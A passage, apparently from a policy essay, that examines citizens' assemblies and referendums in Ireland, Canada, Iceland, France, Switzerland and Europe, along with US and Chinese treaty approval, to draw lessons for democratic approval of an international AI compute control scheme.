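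The Assembly probably changed fewer voters' minds than the sequence of events suggests. *When mini publics and maxi publics coincide* (Farrell, Suiter and colleagues, 2020) found that its members largely favoured liberalising the law from the outset. Thirteen opinion polls before the referendum averaged 65% to 35% for change, and academics who examined the exit polls told the Gazette (2018) that many voters had decided before the official campaign began. The electorate had changed since the conservative majority of 1983 mainly because a new generation had replaced much of the old one, rather than because voters had been converted. Among voters under 25, 87.6% told McShane they had voted Yes, against 41.3% of those aged 65 and over.

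The Assembly's effect on politicians is more plausible, though harder to measure. After hearing the evidence, its members proposed something bolder than party leaders had dared to, and a parliamentary committee then had to explain in public why it agreed or disagreed. No party with seats in parliament opposed the referendum proposal outright. An assembly can show a government that it could win a vote it would otherwise have been afraid to call. This matters less for a compute control scheme, where the main obstacles include other governments and an industry that would lose money.

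### Family and care

The March 2024 proposals went through the same stages but had the opposite result. They concerned two parts of the 1937 constitution, one that bases the family on marriage and another, Article 41.2, that refers to a woman's "life within the home". The Convention had already looked at Article 41.2. The government planned a vote on it for October 2018, but time ran out after a parliamentary committee scheduled hearings.

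Parliament then created a new Citizens' Assembly, on gender equality, in July 2019. It again had 99 citizens chosen at random to reflect the population, with an independent chair, and the pandemic pushed much of its work online. Its report, in June 2021, asked for three constitutional changes, which the Citizens' Assembly summarises. One was an explicit guarantee of gender equality. Another would extend the protection of family life beyond married couples. The last would replace Article 41.2 with a clause obliging the state to take "reasonable measures" to support care, both at home and in the wider community. Law Library's *Examining the Recommendations* records that 75 members voted to replace the old wording. The members had also thought about the bill. They said they were willing to pay higher taxes, according to ability to pay, to make their recommendations a reality, as the Oireachtas'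 *Final Report on Unfinished Democracy* (2022) records. (The Oireachtas is the Irish parliament.)

The parliamentary committee that wrote this report drafted wording for all three changes. The government set that wording aside. It dropped the equality guarantee and wrote its own versions of the other two:

| Subject | What the Assembly recommended | What the government put to voters |
|---|---|---|
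| Equality | An explicit clause on gender equality and non-discrimination | Nothing |
| Family | Protection that does not depend on marriage | A family founded on marriage "or on other durable relationships" |
| Care | A duty on the state to take reasonable measures to support care at home and in the community | A state that would "strive" to support care by family members |

The legal meaning of both phrases was unclear. The electoral commission, An Coimisiún Toghcháin, told households that durable relationships meant "committed and continuing" ones, but it had to add that the courts would eventually decide. The amendment came without a draft law showing what would change in tax, inheritance, welfare or immigration, and the commission concluded that this left voters unsure of its practical effect. On care, the commission's chair had to explain how much force "strive" carried. The wording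 had changed from an obligation to something closer to an aspiration, and people who cared for disabled relatives had the most to lose from that change.

The campaign was also short. The government approved the proposals on 7 December 2023, thirteen weeks before the vote on 8 March, and parliament passed the bills only 44 days before the vote. The commission has since recommended at least 16 weeks between publishing a text and voting on it, and at least 60 days between the order that fixes the date and the vote.

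In a poll a month before the vote, 52% supported the family amendment and 15% opposed it, according to The Irish Times article *Yes campaign in the lead but signs referendum campaign likely to tighten* (2024). But 53% of those polled said they knew "hardly anything at all" about the changes. Voters rejected the family amendment by 67.7% to 32.3%, and it lost in every constituency but one, according to GCN (2024), an Irish LGBTQ+ news outlet. The care amendment lost in every constituency, with 73.9% against, breaking the record No vote set in the presidential age referendum. Turnout was 44.3%, about 30% lower than in the abortion referendum, according to McMorrow.

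The leading explanation is that voters did not know what they were being asked to accept. RED C's *Care and Family Pre-Referendum Data Report 2024* (2024) found that more than half of those who voted had made up their minds in the final week. The most common reason for not voting, given by 22% of a small sample of 227 non-voters, was not understanding the questions. In Ipsos B&A's exit survey, *Family & Care Referendums Voter Survey* (2024), 27% of those who voted No on the family amendment objected to its vague wording, another 16% cited a lack of information, and 17% saw no need for change.

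Distrust of the government is a rival explanation. Only 7% of No voters on the family amendment gave it as their main reason, but two-thirds of all No voters on that amendment thought the government had done a poor job, compared with 37% of Yes voters. All the large parties backed both amendments, but 67% of people who intended to vote for Sinn Féin, then the main opposition party, voted No twice, as did 53% of supporters of Fianna Fáil, which was in the government. Distrustful voters have a good reason to reject a confusing text, and the survey cannot separate the two explanations.

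The Assembly's own wording might have done better with carers, who wanted a real duty on the state, but it might equally have alarmed people who worried about taxes. Nobody tested it, so the defeat is evidence about the text ministers wrote after the Assembly reported, and only weak evidence about the Assembly's judgement.

### How many voters knew, and whether it moved them

In exit polls in both 2018 and 2024, pollsters asked voters about the assembly that had considered the subject of the vote. In 2018, Elkink and colleagues tested voters' knowledge of the Citizens' Assembly with three factual questions and found that those who were aware of it were more likely to vote Yes. Church attendance and age had much stronger effects, but the link with awareness remained after the study accounted for these and for social class, education and place of residence. The researchers conclude that engaging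 citizens in the debate makes them more willing to depart from the status quo.

The causation may also run the other way. People who already wanted the law to change had more reason to follow an assembly that was likely to recommend it, and to remember it with approval afterwards. Researchers cannot tell from a single polling-day survey whether people supported the change before they followed the assembly. They could separate the two explanations only by randomly choosing who hears about an assembly, as some experiments do.

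Jane Suiter, who co-wrote the 2018 study, argues in *Lessons from Ireland's recent referendums* (Suiter, 2018) that the assemblies affected both turnout and how people voted. In *Does deliberation help deliver informed electorates*, Suiter and Reidy (2020) compared Irish referendums with and without a deliberative phase. They found that votes matched voters' underlying values more closely where an assembly had come first, and that the match improved as assemblies became routine. This is encouraging because it concerns the quality of the decision, whichever side won. But the referendums with an assembly were about marriage and abortion, and most people know what they think about those, so their votes would probably have matched their values fairly well anyway.

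In a March 2024 survey for the electoral commission, Ipsos B&A asked 3,557 voters whether there had been a citizens' assembly on gender equality. Only 47% knew that there had. Yes voters were more likely to know than No voters, by 57% to 41% on the family amendment and 60% to 42% on the care amendment.

These figures need a correction, because the survey found too few No voters. It recorded 57% voting No on the family amendment, when the real share was 68%. Ipsos B&A thinks that No voters were more likely to refuse an interview. If the No voters who refused knew as much as those who answered, one can apply the survey's awareness figures to the official results and work out how each group voted:

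| | Family amendment | Care amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Official Yes share | 32% | 26% |
| Yes voters who knew of the assembly | 57% | 60% |
| No voters who knew of the assembly | 41% | 42% |
| Implied Yes share among voters who knew | about 40% | about 33% |
| Implied Yes share among everyone else | about 26% | about 20% |

Voters who knew of the assembly were thus about 14 points more likely to support each amendment. Even if that knowledge caused the whole gap and a publicity campaign had told every voter about the assembly, the family amendment would still have lost by 60% to 40% and the care amendment by two to one, because most people who knew of the assembly voted No.

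Knowing that an assembly took place is also a weak measure of what voters knew about it. The survey did not ask whether they knew what the members had recommended, or that the government's text differed from it. A voter who knew about the difference might have voted No out of loyalty to the assembly. Lafont's fear that what members learn does not reach other voters fits the 2024 result quite well. It fits the 2018 result less well, but by then the country had been arguing about abortion for thirty-five years, and voters had less need to rely on other people's deliberation.

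A referendum on compute control would be more like the care referendum than the abortion referendum. Few people have a settled view on who should license large training runs, and initial support of 52% among people who know almost nothing about the subject may not last through a campaign.

### Canada

Ireland borrowed the idea of citizens' assemblies from two Canadian provinces. Elkink and colleagues note that the results differed, since both Canadian proposals on the voting system failed at a referendum.

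British Columbia's assembly sat in 2004. Organisers drew a man and a woman by lot from each electoral district, added two Indigenous members, and gave them most of a year to learn about voting systems, hold public hearings and deliberate. The members recommended the single transferable vote, in which people rank candidates and each district elects several members. The government had promised in advance to put whatever the assembly proposed to a referendum without changing its substance. But it had also required the proposal to win 60% of the vote across the province and a majority in at least 60% of the districts.

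In May 2005 a majority of voters supported the change, as did a majority in nearly every district. But the overall share fell short of the required 60%, so the old system stayed. The government acknowledged the awkward outcome and called a second vote in 2009 with the same threshold. This time most voters said no. Both sides now had public money for their campaigns, voters could inspect the new electoral map, and the assembly had taken place five years earlier. Any of these could have reduced support, and the two votes alone are not enough to tell which did.

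In the spring of 2007, Ontario's assembly, which had one member from each district, recommended a different system, in which voters choose a local member and a party. The referendum was held that October alongside a provincial election, with a similar double threshold. Only a minority voted for the change, so it would have failed under a simple majority rule too.

Trueblood recommends supermajorities, but in British Columbia a supermajority rule let people who wanted to keep the old system win with fewer votes than the other side. A higher threshold protects people who would lose from a change, but not people who would lose from leaving things as they are. Ireland's simple majority has the reverse effect, although it did not change the results in 2015 or 2018, when the Yes share was above 60%. For compute, the choice of threshold depends on whether it would be worse to wrongly block a limit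 or to wrongly approve one. A 60% threshold would let 41% of voters block a limit on training. People who expect a catastrophe from unrestricted training would oppose that, while people who fear an irreversible concentration of power in the permitting body would favor it.

### Iceland and France

Icelandic voters approved a draft constitution that parliament never enacted. The government sought a new constitution after the banks collapsed in 2008. A large forum of citizens drawn by lot spent a day discussing the values it should express. Voters then elected 25 people to write it, but the Supreme Court annulled the election over procedural faults, so parliament appointed the winners to a council with the same job. The council published its drafts online, took comments from the public and finished in 2011.

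In October 2012 the government held an advisory referendum that asked, among other questions, whether the draft should be the basis for a new constitution, and a clear majority of those who voted said yes. Under the existing constitution, an amendment must pass parliament and then pass again in the new parliament after a general election. The bill did not come to a final vote before the 2013 election, and the parties that then took office did not want to revive it. Opponents could argue that the drafters lacked a proper mandate because their election had been annulled, even though the public had since approved their work.

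The public approved the proposal in an advisory vote, but the result did not bind the people whose approval was required. A referendum on a compute treaty could fail in the same way. Voters might endorse a text that the legislature then declines to ratify, or the next government might refuse to sign the rules needed to carry it out.

The French climate convention failed at a different stage. President Emmanuel Macron convened it in 2019, after months of street protests that had begun over a fuel tax. Its members, chosen by lot, had to find ways to cut greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40% from their 1990 level by 2030, in a spirit of social justice. Macron promised to submit their proposals "without filter" to parliament or a referendum, or to enact them directly by regulation. The members made 149 proposals, and he immediately set aside three and accepted the rest in principle.

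Ministers and members of parliament then weakened or dropped many of the other proposals before the 2021 climate law passed. The convention had also asked for a referendum on adding environmental protection to the constitution. In France, both houses must pass an amendment in identical words before it can go to a referendum. Senators thought a duty to "guarantee" environmental protection went too far. The National Assembly and the Senate could not agree on the verb, and the government abandoned the referendum.

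Macron could not guarantee what he had promised, because the Senate had a veto and his opponents held the majority there. The disappointment was greater because he had promised so much. In early 2021 the members reconvened to grade the government's response and gave it poor marks. The Irish governments promised only to reply, and when they replied late, public complaint was mild by comparison. An authority that convenes an assembly on compute should probably promise no more than it can deliver alone. One country in an international scheme may be able to promise only to argue for the recommendations in negotiations and report back on what happened to them.

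### What gets asked, and what gets remembered

The successes of citizens' assemblies are hard to interpret because governments choose the questions they hear. The Irish government of 2012 put same-sex marriage on the Convention's list when opinion was already moving towards it. Ministers had similar grounds for thinking that a vote on abortion could be won with the right preparation. If governments tend to send assemblies the questions they already hope to win, the assemblies will appear to cause victories that were likely anyway. Assemblies may also let ministers postpone decisions, which is how impressive deliberation in British Columbia and France led to very little law.

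People outside Ireland mostly remember the two victories, on marriage and abortion. Courant observes in *Citizens' Assemblies for Referendums* that these votes seemed to supply the evidence that many theorists' proposals for assemblies chosen by lot had lacked. Far fewer people have heard of the presidential age vote, which came from the same Convention as the marriage vote. A count of referendums also leaves out assemblies whose reports governments ignored, and the 15 Convention recommendations that needed a vote but had not received one by the end of 2018.

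The nearest comparison for Ireland's 2018 abortion referendum, which followed a citizens' assembly, is the 1983 abortion referendum, which did not. The 1983 amendment won two-thirds of the vote and lasted thirty-five years. It lasted because only another referendum could remove it, even though opinion was moving away from it for much of that time. Nobody under 53 in 2018 had been old enough to vote on it. The marriage and abortion amendments have the same protection, so their survival is not good evidence of acceptance. Better evidence is that no large party has campaigned to reverse either one. The government also accepted the result after the 2024 defeats, and the minister responsible ruled out another vote in that government's lifetime, as Echo Live's *As it happened* (2024) reported. The clause about women's life in the home remains in the constitution, although the Assembly, parliament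 and all the large parties had wanted it removed.

If Ireland convenes the assembly on AI that some people there have proposed, its ministers will again choose the question. For an international compute scheme, they would also have to negotiate the text with other governments, so more people would shape it before the vote than shaped the care amendment. One safeguard is to reconvene the assembly's members once the text is final, let them say publicly whether it still reflects their recommendations, and send their verdict to every household before the vote. The French members reconvened and gave a verdict on the climate bill, but only after the cabinet had approved it, and they had no vote on the bill.

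## Referendums on central banks and European treaties

Irish voters knew marriage and family life first-hand. Control of the money supply is as remote from most people as control of compute, though almost everyone feels its effects. A central bank issues a country's currency and sets interest rates that affect mortgages, wages and jobs, and governments deliberately keep its officials at a distance from elected politicians. The comparison with AI is limited because people notice when prices rise, but nobody would notice a disaster that a cap on training runs had prevented.

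Swiss voters have decided repeatedly on their central bank's existence and powers. Several other European electorates have voted on whether to give theirs up.

### Sixteen years to found a Swiss central bank

In the 1880s some twenty to thirty Swiss banks issued their own notes, and cash was often scarce. Voters had rejected a law on banknotes in 1876 and a proposal for a federal monopoly in 1880 (Swiss National Bank, *Chronicle of monetary events*). The main business association then came to support a monopoly. Bolliger (2010) explains in *Banknotenausgabe* that the government won the next vote by leaving something out of its proposal.

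Supporters of a single central bank disagreed about who should own it. The left wanted a state bank whose profits could pay for social reform, while business wanted a private bank under federal supervision. The Federal Council, Switzerland's government, deliberately left the question open, and the upper house of parliament kept it open only by its president's casting vote. The Swiss Federal Assembly's *Arrêté fédéral concernant la révision de l'article 39 de la constitution fédérale* therefore allowed either a state bank or a joint-stock bank that the federation could later buy back. At least two-thirds of the profits would go to the cantons, Switzerland's member states.

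The amendment passed on 18 October 1891 by 231,578 votes to 158,615, and by 14 cantons to 8, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *Botschaft des Bundesrates an die Bundesversammlung, betreffend den Erlaß eines Ausführungsgesetzes*. The Yes share was 59.3% overall and ranged from 8.0% in Geneva to 87.6% in Schaffhausen. Voters had approved a principle, but its supporters disagreed about what it meant.

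The disagreement returned as soon as the government drafted a law to set up the bank. The Federal Council chose a state bank, this time by the federal president's casting vote, and the bill passed the upper house by 20 votes to 17. In Switzerland, opponents of a new law can force a national vote on it by collecting enough signatures, and business groups and French-speaking federalists gathered them easily. *Das Nein zur Bundesbank als Abrechnung mit Radikalen und Sozialisten* (Bolliger, 2010) describes a costly and emotional campaign with nearly 150 public meetings. Hardly anyone disputed the bank's purpose. Opponents called state ownership a first step towards abolishing private property, or a symbol of swollen federal bureaucracy, and supporters attacked high finance, sometimes with an antisemitic undertone. In February 1897, 43.3% voted Yes, on a turnout of 64.6%.

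A second bill failed in parliament in 1901 over a dispute about the bank's headquarters. The act that passed in 1905 gave the bank mixed public and private ownership, and opponents did not force a referendum on it. The Swiss National Bank notes that it opened in June 1907, sixteen years after voters approved the monopoly.

The defeat of 1897 may have helped the bank to last by forcing the two camps to compromise on the one question that divided them, though a state bank might have lasted just as long. The bank's exclusive right to issue notes was at first temporary, and parliament renewed it in 1925, 1935 and 1945, for ten years each time. These renewals did not visibly weaken the bank, but by 1925 it had no obvious replacement.

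A vote on whether large training runs should need a permit would resemble the vote of 1891. The fight over who grants the permits would come later, and a government could not assume that the first majority would hold. A sixteen-year delay would also be far too long, because at the rate of algorithmic progress that Scher and colleagues cite, any compute limit in the original proposal would have become obsolete well before the permit office opened.

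### Votes on the Swiss bank's powers

Swiss citizens can put a constitutional change to a national vote by collecting 100,000 signatures, so voters can change the powers of the Swiss National Bank. In November 2014 they voted on an initiative that would have made the bank hold at least 20% of its assets in gold, store all of it in Switzerland and never sell any. About 10% of its assets were in gold when the campaign began. The bank objected that it would have to buy gold whenever it expanded the money supply and could never sell it, even in a crisis.

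A month before the vote on the Swiss gold initiative, a poll found 44% support (Strasser, *Goldener Käfig für die Nationalbank bleibt chancenlos*, 2019). The Swiss National Bank then took a larger part in the campaign, mostly through statements in the media. All the larger parties also opposed the initiative, including the national leadership of the Swiss People's Party, whose members had launched it. It lost by 1,974,137 votes to 580,528, on a turnout of 49.81% (Swiss Federal Council, *Bundesratsbeschluss über das Ergebnis der Volksabstimmung vom 30. November 2014*, 2015). Support often falls during Swiss campaigns, so the size of the drop is weak evidence of the bank's influence.

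The sovereign money initiative of June 2018 would have given the Swiss National Bank more power. Commercial banks create money when they lend, by crediting the borrower's account with a new deposit. Under the initiative, only the National Bank could have created money, and it would have distributed new money directly to the federation, the cantons or the population. The National Bank opposed this. Its allies predicted that politicians would press it to pay for popular causes, and that it would lose its independence. Burger (2019), in *Das Schweizer Geldsystem bleibt, wie es ist*, reports that 75.7% voted No, on a turnout of 34.6%.

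Opponents of the initiative placed about 90% of the advertisements. Most parties, the employers and the trade unions also opposed it, so the imbalance partly reflects how few organised supporters the proposal had. Still, an institution was campaigning in a vote about its own powers, with better information than anyone else. Outsiders could at least check its arguments against published accounts. A compute authority campaigning against a change to its powers might base its arguments on secret inspections, which voters could not check.

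More than a third of the people surveyed after the 2014 vote could not correctly say what the gold initiative proposed. For *VOTO-Studie zur eidgenössischen Volksabstimmung vom 10. Juni 2018*, Milic, Reiss and Kübler (2018) interviewed 1,509 people after the sovereign money vote. Of those who had voted, 58% said they had found it hard to understand what the proposal was about. Gambling was a familiar subject, and only 24% had the same trouble with a gambling law on the same ballot, although its text ran to fifty pages in the official booklet and the initiative's to two.

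Many voters dealt with the difficulty by relying on others. Among those who voted No, 21% said they had mainly followed the recommendation of someone they trusted, such as the government, a party or a relative. Lafont would accept this if voters had chosen advisers whose values they shared, but the survey cannot show whether they did.

Milic and colleagues also think that low turnout among distrustful people contributed to the clear result. Only 23% of people with little trust in the government voted, against 38% of those with a great deal. The effect was probably small, because the distrustful group made up only about a tenth of the sample. If 38% of them had voted and every additional voter had chosen Yes, the Yes share would have risen from about 24% to about 28%.

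The most recent vote, on 8 March 2026, concerned cash. The Swiss Freedom Movement wanted the constitution to guarantee a sufficient supply of banknotes and coins, according to Bloomberg. It also wanted to require a vote of the people and cantons before another currency could replace the franc, according to blue News. Parliament offered a milder text on the same ballot. That text moved two rules from ordinary law into the constitution, according to easyvote's *Bargeld und Währung*: that the franc is the Swiss currency, and that the National Bank must ensure the supply of cash. It gave the bank no new power but made an existing duty harder to remove.

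Swiss voters rejected an initiative on protecting cash by 54.4% and approved parliament's counter-proposal with 73.4%, according to gfs.bern's *Zusammenfassung der VOX-Analyse März 2026* (2026). Voters can say Yes to both an initiative and its counter-proposal, and then choose which they prefer if both pass. The Yes shares, 45.6% and 73.4%, add up to 119%, so roughly a fifth of voters or more must have supported both, which a ballot with one question would not have shown. From a survey of 3,271 people, gfs.bern concludes that people agreed about protecting cash but disagreed about how to do it.

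A government could similarly put two versions of a compute scheme on the ballot, perhaps one with foreign inspectors and one without, as long as other governments were prepared to sign either.

### Giving up a national currency

Swiss voters can change their central bank's rules without other countries' agreement. Countries that adopted the euro gave up that option under the Maastricht Treaty of 1992, which set up the European Central Bank (ECB) to run the currency. All member states must agree to any change in the bank's basic mandate, so the treaty protects the central bankers' independence more firmly than any national law could.

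Danish voters narrowly rejected the Maastricht Treaty in June 1992. The treaty could not enter into force without Denmark, so one small electorate had blocked it for all twelve member states. The next day President François Mitterrand announced a French referendum, which the constitution did not require. French voters narrowly approved the treaty that September.

The Danish refusal made investors doubt that the single currency would happen, and they sold the weaker European currencies as the French vote approached. Britain and Italy dropped out of the European exchange-rate system in the last days of the French campaign. High German interest rates and a probably overvalued pound also contributed, but the referendum let speculators time their selling to the vote. Developers who expected a country to vote for limits on AI training would have a similar reason to buy chips and start their largest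 runs before polling day.

Denmark approved the Maastricht Treaty at a second referendum in 1993, after winning an exemption from the single currency. The government asked voters to give up that exemption in September 2000, and they refused. Swedish voters rejected the euro in September 2003. In both countries most of the large parties and the main business organisations had supported joining. Days before the Swedish vote, a man murdered the foreign minister, Anna Lindh, one of the best-known Yes campaigners. The proposal lost clearly, although many people had expected sympathy for her to carry it.

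Both refusals have lasted for more than twenty years. Sweden has no formal exemption from the euro. It stays out by declining to join the exchange-rate arrangement that countries must join before adopting the currency, and the other governments have let it do so. The practical effects of the two refusals differ. Sweden lets its currency float and sets its own interest rates. Denmark ties the krone to the euro, so its central bank generally follows the ECB's interest rate changes without having a vote on the council that makes them.

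A state outside a compute control scheme could end up in Denmark's position. If its companies bought chips from member states, those chips might enforce rules its government had no part in setting. A vote to stay out would then have protected the country's right to refuse without giving it much control over those rules.

### Trust in the European Central Bank

Germany gave up the mark without a referendum. Its constitution allows almost no national referendums, and both chambers of parliament approved the Maastricht Treaty by overwhelming majorities in December 1992, although polls showed that a great many Germans wanted to keep the mark. Opponents challenged the treaty in the Federal Constitutional Court, which allowed ratification in 1993 on the understanding that the German parliament would keep substantial powers.

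Opponents kept bringing cases, and in 2020 the same court ruled that the ECB had not properly justified a large bond-buying programme and that the German government and parliament should have challenged it. In 2013, politicians who opposed the rescue of indebted euro countries founded a party, Alternative for Germany. Both developments count as backlash, but they came two decades or more after ratification and followed an economic crisis, so there is little reason to think the lack of a referendum provoked them.

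Eurobarometer, the EU's regular opinion survey, allows a rough comparison of trust in the ECB between countries that voted on the Maastricht Treaty and countries that did not. Of the first eleven euro countries, only France and Ireland held a referendum, and the votes do not seem to have produced lasting trust. More Germans trusted the ECB than distrusted it before the financial crisis of 2008, but the balance turned negative in the following years, and French trust followed much the same course. In Ireland, where voters had approved the treaty by a wide margin, trust collapsed when the state had to accept a rescue loan and its conditions. Among the countries without a referendum, trust also collapsed in Spain but held up much better in Finland and the Netherlands.

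The pattern matches how much damage the crisis did in each country. Two countries with a referendum are too few for a proper test, and any goodwill from 1992 could have faded long before the crisis. Still, on this evidence, how an institution performs matters far more to public trust than how the public first approved it.

Trust in the bank is also different from acceptance of the currency. Eurobarometer surveys found that majorities in most euro countries, including Greece, still supported the euro through the worst of the crisis. People can think an institution does its job badly and still prefer it to the upheaval of leaving. A compute authority could likewise survive public dislike if people feared the alternative more.

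### Repeat votes

When every member state must ratify a treaty, a No vote in one country puts its government under pressure to hold a second vote. European governments have held second votes three times, and on a fourth occasion they rewrote the treaty. The Nice Treaty changed the EU's voting rules to prepare for new members. The Constitutional Treaty would have replaced the existing treaties with a single text, and the Lisbon Treaty later made most of the same changes by amending the existing treaties.

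| Rejection | What governments offered next | What happened to the treaty text | Next decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark, Maastricht, 1992 | Exemptions from the single currency, common defence, EU citizenship and parts of justice policy | Unchanged | Referendum in 1993: Yes |
| Ireland, Nice, 2001 | Declarations on Irish neutrality, and a constitutional ban on joining a common EU defence without another vote | Unchanged | Referendum in 2002: Yes |
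| France and the Netherlands, Constitutional Treaty, 2005 | No constitutional title, flag or anthem | Recast as the Lisbon Treaty | Votes in both parliaments in 2008: Yes |
| Ireland, Lisbon, 2008 | Guarantees on tax, neutrality and abortion, and a permanent Irish seat on the European Commission | Unchanged | Referendum in 2009: Yes |

The two Irish reversals came about in different ways. On Nice, the number of No votes hardly changed between 2001 and 2002, while the number of Yes votes roughly doubled, so few people seem to have changed their minds. Supporters had stayed at home the first time, and the defeat brought them out. On Lisbon, the number of No votes fell steeply, so many people must have switched or abstained. The guarantees may have persuaded them, but the banking crisis had also struck between the 2008 and 2009 votes and made EU membership look much safer.

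Denmark is the best counterexample to critics' claim that governments repeat a vote until they get the answer they want. It got a materially different deal, and its voters have controlled that deal ever since. They kept the euro exemption in 2000 and the justice exemption in 2015, and gave up the defence exemption in 2022, a few months after Russia invaded Ukraine. Ireland's concessions were smaller and mostly confirmed what the treaties already allowed. But if many people had voted No because they feared for neutrality or the tax rate, a binding promise on those points did address their objection.

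The treatment of the French and Dutch votes is harder to defend. Governments kept most of the institutional changes that voters had rejected, dropped the symbols, and sent the revised text to the French and Dutch parliaments without a second referendum in either country. Nicolas Sarkozy had said before winning the French presidency in 2007 that he would do this, which gave him some claim to a mandate. The Dutch government argued that the new text was no longer a constitution.

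The resentment that followed is hard to measure, but in Denmark the opposition left clear traces. On the night of the 1993 result, police in Copenhagen fired on rioters and wounded several. Opponents had already formed the June Movement, named after the month of the first vote, and it held seats in the European Parliament from 1994 until 2009. Ireland produced no lasting party of this kind. Libertas, which had campaigned against Lisbon, failed to win an Irish seat in the European election of June 2009, before the second referendum.

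In the Netherlands a reaction came in 2016, when campaigners used a new law that let citizens demand advisory referendums on legislation to force a vote on an EU agreement with Ukraine. Some of the organisers said openly that their real target was the EU. Voters rejected the agreement, but the government ratified it after obtaining a legal clarification from the other member states, and parliament abolished the referendum law in 2018. The treatment of the 2005 vote probably contributed to the Dutch campaign, but so did the debt crisis and the arguments about immigration. Surveys that followed the same people before and after a repeat vote could separate these causes, but researchers rarely have such data. Experiments can at least vary the margin or the turnout and hold everything else constant.

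Governments can prevent one country's voters from blocking a treaty for the others by not requiring unanimous ratification. This also removes most of the reason to hold a second referendum in that country. The euro countries' budget treaty of 2012 needed ratification by only twelve of the seventeen countries that then used the euro. If Irish voters had rejected it, the other countries would have gone ahead without Ireland, which would have had no access to the new rescue fund. Irish voters approved the treaty in their first vote.

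### Whether voters answer the question on the paper

Surveys only partly support the claim, often made by politicians who lose a referendum, that voters were punishing the government. In polls conducted for the European Commission after the 2005 votes, French No voters talked mostly about jobs and the economy, while Dutch No voters most often complained of too little information. Opposition to the government ranked lower in both countries. In Ireland, lack of information was also the main reason No voters gave after the first Lisbon vote.

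Worry about unemployment arguably had little to do with the Constitutional Treaty, which would have had little effect on French jobs. But it was also a judgement on the EU's economic policies, which the treaty restated at length. Researchers who sort such replies into "about the treaty" and "about something else" have to make many such decisions, and their conclusions depend on them. People may also give a pollster a more respectable reason than the one that moved them. It therefore helps to compare votes with opinions of the government, as the survey after Ireland's family and care referendums did, although a link between the two does not prove a protest vote.

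Swiss voters seem to stick more closely to the question. In the 2018 survey, opponents of sovereign money mostly feared a risky experiment, and 17% of its supporters said they distrusted commercial banks, which is a relevant reason. In March 2026, those who voted to keep the public broadcaster's licence fee said they wanted a strong, independent broadcaster. Swiss governments don't resign when they lose a vote, and another national ballot is usually only months away, so a protest vote achieves little. A single national vote on a compute treaty, called by a prime minister whose reputation depended on it, would give people much more reason to vote on something other than the treaty.

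### Iceland's vote on whether to negotiate

On 29 August 2026 Icelanders voted on whether to resume talks on joining the EU, which an earlier government had suspended in 2013. The current government had planned the vote for 2027 but, according to Fortune (2026), brought it forward after the American president, Donald Trump, mistakenly named Iceland several times while talking about acquiring Greenland. Ísland.is' *Public referendum 29 August 2026* (2026) states that the vote was advisory. A Yes would have committed the country only to negotiating, and any agreement would have gone to a second referendum.

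Icelanders rejected reopening EU membership talks by 118,040 votes to 105,339 on a turnout of 82.6%, according to the electoral commission's figures in Outlook India's *Icelanders Reject Bid To Reopen EU Membership Negotiations*. A majority voted Yes only in Reykjavik, PBS reported. Although the official question was about talks, campaigners argued about membership. The fishing industry feared that foreign fleets would enter Icelandic waters, and other opponents objected to losing sovereignty. NPR's *Icelanders vote 'no' to talks aimed at joining the EU* (2026) also reported concern about replacing the króna with the euro.

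Icelandic voters who were unsure about the terms had a good reason to vote Yes and wait to see them. But there was no text yet, so opponents could describe the worst likely outcome on fishing. Brussels had appeared willing to compromise on fishing, according to Mint's *'Fishing, sovereignty and economic policy'*, but supporters had no agreed clause to show voters. Trueblood recommends using referendums to approve constitutional changes rather than to start them, and the Icelandic campaign illustrates one reason. A government that sought permission to negotiate a compute treaty would also have to defend inspections and limits that nobody had yet drafted.

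The early vote did spare Iceland and its neighbours some of the trouble that followed the Danish and Irish refusals. Other governments had not spent years negotiating an agreement, and nobody needed to offer concessions to rescue one. The Express Tribune (2026) reported that the prime minister, Kristrún Frostadóttir, who had campaigned for a Yes, called the outcome a victory for democracy and ruled out talks during her term, which runs until 2028. Before the count finished, she said she did not sense any bitterness, while an opponent of the talks spoke of wounds that the government could heal by dropping the subject. Both politicians had reasons to say these things, so neither remark is good evidence of how Yes voters felt.

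The government could respect this No vote by doing nothing, whereas the 2012 Yes vote on Iceland's draft constitution needed action by two successive parliaments.

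## Treaties that legislatures approved, rejected or never saw

Iceland's government asked voters before it negotiated. Most governments negotiate first and then submit the text to a legislature, and some never submit it for approval at all. For a compute control scheme, the approval procedures of the United States and China matter most, because the draft by Scher and colleagues puts these two governments in charge, and both would probably insist on being keyholders in any scheme built into chips.

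### How the United States joins an agreement

American presidents negotiate international agreements and largely choose which kind of approval to seek. Mulligan's Congressional Research Service report *International Law and Agreements* (2023) distinguishes treaties from executive agreements. A treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators present. Congress can authorise an executive agreement through an ordinary law, and presidents make some on their own authority.

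| Route | Who must agree | Arms-control example | How the United States can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | The president and two-thirds of senators present | Chemical Weapons Convention, 1997 | In practice, the president withdraws |
| Law passed by both houses | The president and a majority in each house | Interim agreement on Soviet and American missiles, 1972 | The president withdraws, or Congress repeals the law |
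| President alone | The president | Iran nuclear deal, 2015 | Any later president stops carrying it out |

If all 100 senators vote, 34 can stop a treaty. The seventeen least populous states, home to fewer than one in ten Americans, elect that many. The last column shows that the two-thirds requirement applies to joining a treaty but not to leaving one. The Senate approved the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty overwhelmingly in 1988, but it had no vote on the decision to leave in 2019.

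A US president might not be able to avoid Congress by calling a compute agreement something other than a treaty. A 1961 law forbids presidents to commit the United States to militarily significant cuts in its armaments without a treaty or an act of Congress. Whether a limit on AI training counts as a limit on armaments is an open question.

The House of Representatives doesn't vote on treaties, but it often votes on the laws that put them into effect. Many agreements are not self-executing, according to a Congressional Research Service summary reproduced by Soto (2015) in *Congressional Research*. American officials cannot enforce such an agreement until Congress passes a law that gives them the power. A compute treaty would almost certainly need such a law, because officials would have to be able to fine companies that hid their chips. Approving the treaty and passing the law would be separate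 domestic decisions, possibly years apart.

### China's Standing Committee

In China the State Council, the country's cabinet, negotiates treaties, and the constitution gives the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress the power to ratify the important ones. The Standing Committee has about 170 members and meets roughly every two months, while the full Congress has nearly 3,000 deputies and meets for a week or two each year. The Committee decides by a majority of its whole membership. A 1990 law lists the agreements that must go to the Committee, including those on peace, territory and extradition and those that conflict with existing law. The State Council can approve most others itself. A treaty that let American inspectors into Chinese data centres would conflict with the laws on state secrets, so it would very probably go to the Committee.

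Even a unanimous vote by the Committee cannot show whether the public supports a treaty, quietly opposes it or is indifferent. Chinese voters directly elect only the lowest tiers of people's congresses, each tier elects the one above, and the Communist Party controls who can run. Opponents of a treaty cannot campaign against it, and members almost never vote a proposal down.

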